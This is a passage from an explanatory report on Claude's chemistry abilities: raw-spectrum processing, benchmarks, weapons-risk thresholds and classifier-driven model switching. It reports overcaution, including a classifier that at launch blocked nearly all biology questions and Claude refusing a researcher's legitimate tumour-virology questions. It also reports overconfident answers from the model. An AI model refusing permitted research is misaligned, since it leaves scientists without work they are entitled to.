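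The losses in the table also don't directly give the number of exchangeable hydrogens. Claude pointed out that the region around 8.36 ppm had contained a sharp one-hydrogen multiplet as well, so exchange can't explain the whole loss there. Adding acid can shift other peaks, and this multiplet may have moved. A doublet of 0.63 hydrogens had appeared at 5.96 ppm, where there was no signal before. It was probably hidden under one of the broad peaks in the first spectrum.

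The correction is encouraging, but the reviewer caught a contradiction within Claude's answer and might have missed a mistake that appeared in both the table and the headline, such as a wrong choice of region. The shake is standard advice for broad peaks, so the main benefit of having Claude recommend it is speed. Claude suggested it 23 minutes after receiving the file, and the laboratory ran the test three days after the first spectrum.

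### Decoding the LC-MS file

In the LC-MS run, the sample's components left a column at different times. A photodiode-array detector measured how strongly each absorbed ultraviolet (UV) light at many wavelengths, and a mass spectrometer then measured its mass. The instrument stored everything in one file, `sample.lcd`, in a format meant for the manufacturer's software. Claude looked for a tool to read the file in Claude Science's catalogue and in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, but found none, so it had to work out the format itself.

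Outsiders had already documented part of the format, which Anthropic describes as undocumented. The `.lcd` extension belongs to the instrument maker Shimadzu, and chromConverter's *read_shimadzu_lcd* describes a free reader for these files, written in the programming language R. A companion page, chromConverter's *read_sz_lcd_3d*, describes the layout of the UV data byte by byte. The package's documentation dates from April 2025 at the latest, more than a year before Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, so Claude may have learned some of the layout in training. The package doesn't list full mass spectra among the data it can extract, so Claude probably had to work out more of their layout from the file.

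The UV data is easy to decode incorrectly because the file stores each value as a change from the previous one, so a single misread change also makes the later values in that segment wrong. Claude found the relevant data among 281 streams in the file and accepted its decoding only after several checks.

For the mass data, Claude added up the ion intensities in each of the 2,664 scans and compared the sums with totals stored by the manufacturer's software. All of them matched exactly, which would be practically impossible by chance. The sums would match even if the intensities were assigned to the wrong masses, but Claude also confirmed the mass scale against values elsewhere in the file.

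The evidence for the UV data, which the purity figure depends on, is weaker. All 3,751 blocks ended at the right byte, and the wavelength scale matched stored values. These checks show that Claude divided the data correctly, but they don't compare each absorbance with an independent value. The file contained a summary trace from the manufacturer that could have been used for that comparison, but Claude couldn't decode it.

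After 19 minutes and 60 tool calls, Claude reported one main component at 4.34 minutes with a mass of 504 daltons. Four ions support that mass:

| Ion | Measured mass | Mass of the molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule plus a hydrogen ion | 505 | 505 − 1 = 504 |
| Two molecules plus a hydrogen ion | 1009 | (1009 − 1) / 2 = 504 |
| Molecule minus a hydrogen ion | 503 | 503 + 1 = 504 |
| Molecule plus acetate | 563 | 563 − 59 = 504 |

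The laboratory's report also shows the ions at 505 and 503. Claude warned that this type of mass spectrometer measures only to the nearest whole unit, which isn't precise enough to establish a molecular formula. It also said it had inferred the scale for converting stored numbers to absorbance and rebuilt the manufacturer's unreadable summary trace from the rest of the UV data.

Kamber also asked about a figure by placing a marker on it. Claude went back to the underlying data and answered in 29 seconds. Its explanation included a delay of 2.3 to 2.5 seconds as the liquid travelled from the UV detector to the mass spectrometer. This delay accounts for the ions peaking at 4.38 minutes, 0.04 minutes after the UV signal.

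### The purity match is a coincidence

Claude reported a purity of 96.4% and the laboratory 96.33%. Both figures are the main peak's share of the total UV area. Agilent, another instrument maker, defines UV purity in the same way, using the summed area of all peaks as the total. The result therefore depends on which peaks the total includes, and Claude and the laboratory used different ones:

| | Laboratory | Claude |
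|---|---|---|
| Peaks counted | seven, from 3.46 minutes | three, from 0 minutes |
| Purity as reported | 96.33% | 96.4% |
| Purity counting only from 3.46 minutes | 96.33% | 98.8% |

Claude's three peaks included the void peak, which comes from material that passes through the column without being held back. Chemists commonly leave this peak out because it is often just the solvent that carried the sample. The main peak is 96.4% of the three-peak total and 98.8% of the total counted from 3.46 minutes, which excludes the void peak. If the three peaks total 100 units, the smaller total is 96.4 / 0.988 ≈ 97.6 units, so the void peak accounts for about 2.4 units and the one remaining peak for about 1.2.

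The laboratory found six minor peaks totalling 3.67% of the area. Five of them, totalling 2.1%, are barely visible in Claude's trace. Including the void peak lowered Claude's purity figure by about as much as missing the small peaks raised it. Recalculated on the laboratory's basis, Claude's impurities come to 1.2%, about a third of the laboratory's total. The sample would fail a 98% purity requirement on the laboratory's figure but pass on Claude's recalculated one.

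The missing peaks explain most of the gap between 96.33% and 98.8%. Removing them from the laboratory's table would raise its figure to about 98.4% (96.33 / 97.9). The remaining 0.4 points come mostly from the sixth minor peak, which is about 1.6% in the laboratory's table and 1.2% in Claude's.

Kamber doesn't explain why the small peaks nearly vanished, but the type of trace may be responsible. Claude used a max-absorbance plot, which shows the highest absorbance at any wavelength for each moment (Waters, *How to work with 3D PDA data in Empower Software (Part 2)*). Taking the highest of many noisy readings raises the baseline, and a small peak can disappear if another wavelength has a higher background. Claude had decoded the absorbance at every wavelength, so it could have plotted a single wavelength to see whether the small peaks came back.

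Kamber discloses the different peak sets and gives the 98.8% figure. Anthropic's post presents the two purity figures as a match without mentioning that the peak sets differ, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* repeats the match. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* (2026) does report that Claude and the laboratory treated several minor peaks differently.

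### How much time Claude saved

The published times measure different parts of the job:

| Time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 min 49 s | operator's phasing, baseline correction, peak picking and integration for the first NMR spectrum |
| 2 min 1 s | operator's processing of the exchange spectrum |
| 23 min | Claude's processing of the first NMR spectrum, with a peak table and the advice to run a D₂O shake |
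| 18 min | Claude's first comparison with the exchange spectrum, before the correction |
| 19 min | Claude's decoding and analysis of the LC-MS file |
| 30 to 60 min | Anthropic's estimate for a chemist analysing one sample by hand |
| about 2 hours | from loading the LC-MS sample to the laboratory's LC-MS report |
| 4 days | from the first NMR spectrum to the laboratory's finished report |

For the first NMR spectrum, Claude took almost 13 times as long as the operator. But the operator's time doesn't include working out coupling constants, interpreting the peaks or writing anything up, and Claude did some of each. Anthropic's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes for a chemist working by hand is meant to cover the whole analysis, both NMR and LC-MS, although the company doesn't say how it arrived at that range. Compared with that estimate, Claude's 23 minutes for the two files is a modest saving.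 Adding the exchange comparison brings Claude's total to at least 41 minutes, which is within the estimated range.

The four-day figure is a poor measure of processing speed. The laboratory recorded the exchange spectrum three days after the first one, so most of the delay came before it had all the data. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to other work that came in between. Faster processing would shorten it only if the laboratory acted on the results promptly, for example by running the exchange test on the same day.

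Claude's larger advantage is that a chemist can do something else while it works, and can start many sessions at once. At the operator's pace, 50 spectra would take about an hour and a half of continuous clicking. If 50 Claude sessions ran in parallel at the speed of this one, they would finish in 23 minutes. Claude would be faster than the operator from around 13 spectra. But Kamber ran only two sessions together, and expects the procedure to extend to many but hasn't shown it. Someone would also have to check the 50 results, since the missed LC-MS peaks show that a plausible number can't be accepted without checking.

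Claude also saved its reader for `.lcd` files as reusable code, so it should process the next file from the same instrument faster, without decoding the format from scratch. For routine NMR processing, a laboratory could instead use a fixed program, such as the one in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, which accepts raw files from Bruker, Varian and JEOL instruments. A language model is more useful when the format is unfamiliar or the peaks need interpreting.

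### Evidence from more samples

A single sample can't show how often Claude gets such work right. Even if this run counts as a complete success, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%. Kamber doesn't say how Anthropic chose the sample or whether the company tried others, and reports only one session for each type of data. The sample was also fairly easy, since one component dominated the UV trace. Crude reaction mixtures, where several products overlap, would be a harder test.

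Nobody appears to have published a larger test of Opus 5 on raw files. The closest later evidence is *LabOPBench* (October 2026), a benchmark on laboratory decisions that includes 42 questions on NMR and 48 on LC-MS. It tested Opus 4.7, which got about 41% of the NMR questions and 58% of the LC-MS questions right. The LC-MS score was the highest of the eight models listed. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on NMR with 47 to 49%, or about three more correct answers than Opus 4.7. The benchmark asks models to answer questions rather than process an instrument's files, so it can't show whether Opus 5 would repeat its August result on other samples.

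## Chemistry tasks still ahead and the limits on weapons-related help

In June, Anthropic said it wanted to improve Claude at four tasks besides reading spectra: reading and drawing chemical structures, planning reactions, explaining reaction mechanisms, and understanding the chemistry literature. It said that work on some was further along than on others, and that retrosynthesis (planning a synthesis by working backwards from the target molecule) was "still being scoped".

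### One score for several tasks

The best evidence since then comes from Organic chemistry V2, a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Its single score covers working out structures from spectra, designing multi-step syntheses, predicting reaction products and interpreting images of structures. Anthropic had recently added harder problems that expert chemists recommended, so the scores can't be compared with those from the earlier version.

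The card compares Opus 5 with three other models, including Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations. *Organic Chemistry* (2026), from the ranking site AnotherWrapper, gives a later score for Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Organic chemistry V2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6 |

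Opus 5's 2.7-point lead over Mythos 5 could easily be due to chance. Anthropic ran 1,260 attempts with Opus 5. Even if each attempt was on a different problem and Mythos 5 had as many, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. The 11-point gain over Opus 4.8 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The card doesn't break the score down by task. If the four kinds of problem had equal weight, a model could score 62% by getting 62% on each, or 90% on spectra, 80% on images, 50% on reaction products and 28% on syntheses. A chemist would use those two models differently. The models could also run code and install software during the test, so the scores measure how Claude performs with tools rather than from memory.

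### Reading and drawing structures

Chemists draw molecules in a shorthand where each line is a bond and each unlabelled corner or line end is a carbon atom. They leave out the hydrogens on carbon. A drawing of caffeine has three short lines with unlabelled ends, each standing for a CH₃ group. A model that misses one of them reads caffeine as theobromine (from cocoa), theophylline (an asthma drug) or paraxanthine (which the body makes from caffeine), depending on which line it missed.

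Wedge-shaped lines show whether a bond points towards the viewer or away. Swapping the two directions can turn a molecule into its mirror image. Anthropic cites thalidomide, a sedative whose mirror image causes birth defects, as a reason to read such details correctly.

This task is fairly easy to score. The model writes the structure as SMILES, and a program converts both its answer and the correct one to a standard form and checks whether they match. If the answer is a systematic name, a program can first convert it to a structure. Partial credit is risky because a molecule missing just one of caffeine's CH₃ groups would score as very similar to caffeine, although a pharmacist could not substitute it for caffeine.

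The June results don't show how well Claude reads structures from images, because Kamber gave it every structure as SMILES. Organic chemistry V2 includes images, but without a separate score for them, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often Opus 5 misreads one.

### Planning reactions

Paracetamol is 4-aminophenol with an acetyl group on its nitrogen. A chemist planning its synthesis might first remove the acetyl group on paper, leaving 4-aminophenol, and then trace that compound back to 4-nitrophenol, which has NO₂ in place of NH₂. In the laboratory, the chemist would work in the opposite direction, converting the NO₂ to NH₂ and then adding the acetyl group.

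A plan can use two sensible reactions and still make the wrong compound if it puts them in the wrong order. 4-Nitrophenol has no NH₂ group, so adding the acetyl group first would put it on the oxygen. Converting the NO₂ group to NH₂ afterwards would give 4-aminophenyl acetate, the isomer that is hardest to distinguish from paracetamol by NMR.

Predicting the product of one reaction usually has a single right answer, so it can be scored in the same way as reading a drawing. A whole route is harder to score because comparing it with the published route would mark good alternatives wrong. A program can check whether the starting materials are for sale, but checking whether every step will work takes an expert or an experiment.

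Errors also accumulate over a long route. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a five-step route is completely correct 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a ten-step route 35% of the time. High accuracy on single reactions is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan a long route.

Another obstacle, according to Anthropic, is that chemists publish few failed reactions. Training on papers therefore gives a model many examples of a reaction working and few of the conditions under which it doesn't. Retrosynthesis software has existed for years, but Anthropic says the average chemist in a university or small laboratory still doesn't use it. Hu and colleagues used one such program to generate precursors in their Stanford study.

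Organic chemistry V2 includes both routes and reaction products, again without separate scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a more specialized model, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for biology. OpenAI tested it with industry experts on medicinal chemistry (the design of drug molecules) and other subjects. OpenAI found it better at useful biological work than the ordinary GPT-5.5. That is encouraging for drug research in general, but it doesn't establish that the model can plan a synthesis.

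### Explaining mechanisms

A mechanism is the sequence of steps by which bonds break and form during a reaction. Chemists draw a curved arrow for each pair of electrons that moves. For example, ethyl acetate reacts with hydroxide (OH⁻) to give acetate and ethanol. In the accepted mechanism, hydroxide bonds to the carbonyl carbon, and a pair of electrons from the double bond moves onto the carbonyl oxygen. That pair then moves back to re-form the double bond, and the bond between the carbon and the oxygen carrying the ethyl group breaks. The ethyl group leaves with that oxygen and picks up a hydrogen to become ethanol.

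Hydroxide could also give the same products by attacking the CH₂ group and pushing out acetate in a single step. To find out which mechanism occurs, chemists can use hydroxide containing the heavy isotope oxygen-18. In the accepted mechanism the heavy oxygen ends up in the acetate, and in the other it ends up in the ethanol. Experiments on simple esters support the accepted mechanism.

A model can therefore predict the right products from the wrong mechanism. Software can check that each step conserves atoms and charge, but both of these mechanisms would pass. A better test would be to ask the model where the heavy oxygen goes, or to have chemists grade each arrow.

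Anthropic's examples of what Organic chemistry V2 covers don't include mechanisms. Even if the test includes some, Opus 5's score of 61.6% is very weak evidence of how well the model explains them.

### Reading the chemistry literature

A chemistry paper typically shows one molecular skeleton with a variable group marked R, then gives each compound a code. A table might list compound 3b as "R = CH₃, 82%", while the supporting information gives its NMR peaks and describes its synthesis only as "general procedure B". To answer a question about 3b, a model has to combine the drawing, the table and the procedure.

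An evaluator could compare the model's records with ones that chemists had checked by hand. Suppose a paper reports 40 compounds, and the model returns 38 records, 36 of them right. It has found 90% of the compounds (36/40), and 95% of its records are correct (36/38). Both figures matter, because missing compounds make the data incomplete and a chemist could waste lab time on an invented one.

The nearest evidence on Claude comes from neuroscience. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes how Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute used the app to write literature reviews. Some agents extracted the central claim and main number from each of thousands of papers, and others wrote the text and checked the citations. The process has produced about ten reviews, whereas a single review could previously take Lecoq's team up to two years.

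Lecoq gave Mackenzie a more mixed account in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. The reviews covered many more papers than human-written ones and recorded where each fact came from, but they contained occasional mistakes, so researchers still had to check them carefully. Claude couldn't read paywalled papers. It also had to be told to weigh a paper's quality, and even then did so imperfectly.

Anthropic says much of the useful data in chemistry is in subscription journals, so paywalls would be a serious handicap. Overconfidence is another concern, because a wrong yield or solvent looks as plausible in a table as a right one. In tests that weren't specific to chemistry, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave more right answers than Opus 4.8 but also invented facts slightly more often, and that it sometimes stated answers confidently when it was unsure.

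### Free credits and Claude Science

Chemists can apply for free use of Claude through AI for Science, which Anthropic began in May 2025. In the June post, Anthropic expanded the programme to support chemistry more explicitly. The change may have been slow to take effect, because on 27 August Anthropic said the programme had so far mainly supported biology and now wanted applicants from other fields. It offered up to $50,000 in credits per project. It also opened 10,000 subscription seats to laboratories at universities and nonprofit institutes. Standard seats are free, and seats with higher usage limits cost $15 a month.

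*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had supported hundreds of projects by October in fields including chemistry, but doesn't say how many were in chemistry.

Claude Science, the app in which Kamber processed the raw instrument files, came out in beta for paying subscribers on 30 June. Users give instructions in ordinary language to a coordinating agent, which can start specialist agents and use more than 60 ready-made skills and database connections, including some for chemical structures. The app displays molecules and keeps the code behind each figure. It runs on the laboratory's own computers and sends Claude only what each step needs.

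At the launch event, Anthropic's Zubair Jandali said Claude could now run life-sciences research rather than only help with it (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). This goes much further than the "modest" claim in the June chemistry post. It also fits poorly with advice from Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, who told customers in January not to let Claude work without people in the loop.

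Early users' accounts fit the January advice better. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that Claude often suggested the three next steps he had in mind and a couple he hadn't thought of. Some of the ideas led nowhere, but his team could work through them faster. Early testers asked for a button that makes Claude recheck its output sceptically, and Francis said these rechecks noticeably improved accuracy. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, liked being able to follow each step and the reason for it.

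The users in Anthropic's announcement are Lecoq, Francis and a company that designs medicines to reach particular tissues. All three planned to keep using the app, but none is a synthetic chemist. Kamber's analysis of one sample remains the most detailed account of what the app can do in chemistry.

### Two thresholds for weapons risk

Better chemistry help also carries a risk. Drug chemists and people making toxic agents both need advice on synthesis routes, the conditions for each step and how to purify the product. Chemists predict toxicity to avoid it, but someone else could use the same predictions to look for toxic molecules. The text of a request often doesn't show which kind of person is asking.

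Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

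Anthropic treats Opus 5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. It had already treated earlier models as reaching CB-1, including Sonnet 4.6, the weakest Claude model in the NMR test. The company calls this a conservative choice because it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached the threshold. Its protections include classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time), a bug bounty programme and security against theft of the model. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

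All five automated evaluations in the weapons-risk part of the Opus 5 system card are biological. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It ran only automated tests because it judged Opus 5 no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. The card therefore doesn't show how much Opus 5 would help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic does monitor for chemical risks, and its classifiers block high-priority chemical-weapons content that has no legitimate use.

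### Sending requests to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use. To make that possible, it added classifiers that divert some requests to a weaker model, a process it calls fallback. The user then sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the first biology classifier was deliberately broad, because refining it before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. At launch, the classifier blocked nearly all biology questions, including harmful and dual-use requests and many that were almost certainly harmless.

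Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the early August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to everyday health questions, classroom biology and clinical work. Anthropic still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development.

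Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design to the list. A companion page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, gives the rules for the Opus models. Together they tell a chemist this:

| Model | What happens to chemistry requests |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | no fallback for biology, chemistry or life-science questions |
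| Opus 5.5 | dual-use requests in areas like toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | many dual-use requests in areas like toxicology, drug design and molecular design go to Opus 5 |

Neither page has a separate list for chemistry or mentions spectra, synthesis routes or mechanisms. Planning the synthesis of a drug candidate presumably counts as drug development, but checking the NMR spectrum of a new dye doesn't clearly fit any of the listed areas. Anthropic said more broadly in August that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models, although its next sentence mentioned only professional biology and drug development.

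The classifiers also check the files and search results that Claude reads, so an attached paper can cause a switch even if the question is routine.

### What a chemist loses in the switch

Organic chemistry V2 gives a rough idea of the cost. The table uses the Mythos scores as a stand-in for Fable without its safeguards, since Fable 5 is based on Mythos 5:

| Time | Restricted model (%) | Model answering diverted requests (%) | Change |
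|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, 58.9 | Opus 4.8, 50.4 | −8.5 points |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5, 58.9 | Opus 5, 61.6 | +2.7 points |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, 69.2 | Opus 5, 61.6 | −7.6 points |

So in August, switching a chemist to Opus 5 caused no measurable loss of performance on self-contained problems. The performance gap reopened when Mythos 5.1 came out.

Performance on long projects was still uneven in August. Anthropic had models plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic used these three runs, a very small sample, to argue that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5 despite similar test scores. The same weakness would frustrate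 a chemist who wanted help with a long synthesis project.

Later figures show that the loss in performance depends on how much of the work the safeguards affect. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, so the safeguards rarely interfered. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. If chemistry projects resemble those tasks, a scientist whose entire project had to run on Opus would lose far more than one who was switched to it occasionally.

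### Complaints about blocked work

The restrictions drew criticism as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over questions being rerouted in areas including biological and chemical research. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the rerouting "sometimes comically" broad, but accepted that Anthropic had real worries about misuse.

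Some of the questions Francis's team asked about herpesviruses and brain tumours led to an outright refusal from Claude rather than a switch. Francis told Mackenzie that the guardrails were too stifling for work that had nothing to do with biosecurity. He also said he understood why Anthropic wanted to be careful.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when real misuse is rare. If one in 100,000 requests about toxic compounds came from someone who wanted a weapon, a classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Halving the false alarms would still leave about 500. These figures are illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to calculate the real ratio. It reports the 85% fall in fallbacks, but says only that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research.

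Anthropic also has its own interest in drug research, which makes access to its best models a more sensitive question. It is starting preclinical drug programmes for neglected diseases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* reported that it has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, though a spokesperson said the lab wasn't specifically for drug discovery. A drug company that can't use Anthropic's strongest model may wonder whether Anthropic's own scientists can. But Anthropic loses revenue when it blocks paying customers, so it has a commercial reason not to block more than it thinks necessary.

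### The case for caution

Anthropic argues that missing a harmful request is much worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm sends a chemist to a model that is still good. In its assessments, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities that they couldn't get elsewhere. If that is right, the usual objection that the information is already in textbooks is weaker.

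"Making Claude a chemist" also argues that legitimate and dangerous research can look alike in detail. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A classifier that blocked every request about isolating a toxin would have blocked that project too. Anthropic sees this overlap as a reason to check who the user is, since the content of a request can't show whether the research is legitimate.

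There is some evidence that the threat is real. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that this year the company cut off several users whose work looked close to weapons research and who had concealed their location and the purpose of the work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant harm, and Reuters notes that the company's claims about such cases met some scepticism.

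The published evidence supports the limits less strongly for chemistry than for biology. Anthropic's examples of what its strongest models can do are biological, and it has given no comparable measurement of how much they would help someone make a chemical weapon. Caution may still be right, since chemical weapons can kill many people, but without that measurement it is harder to judge whether the limits on chemistry are proportionate.

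### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic is responding to the complaints by giving known scientists fewer restrictions. On 27 August it said it was working with the US government on a programme that would let life-sciences professionals use Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, described the programme as established and said enrolment would open to scientists soon.

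The Life Sciences Verification Program is now open to applicants. Anthropic says the program gives verified organizations access to its most capable models for their own research and development, and it offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists through the program. Safeguards still apply to members but are more permissive. Separately, Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

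The programme appears to suit a medicinal chemist at a drug company. It is less clear whether other chemists qualify, because Anthropic describes the programme in terms of life-sciences organizations and biology-related work. A chemist who develops dyes or battery materials could have a request diverted because it resembles molecular design, yet work for an organization that doesn't qualify.
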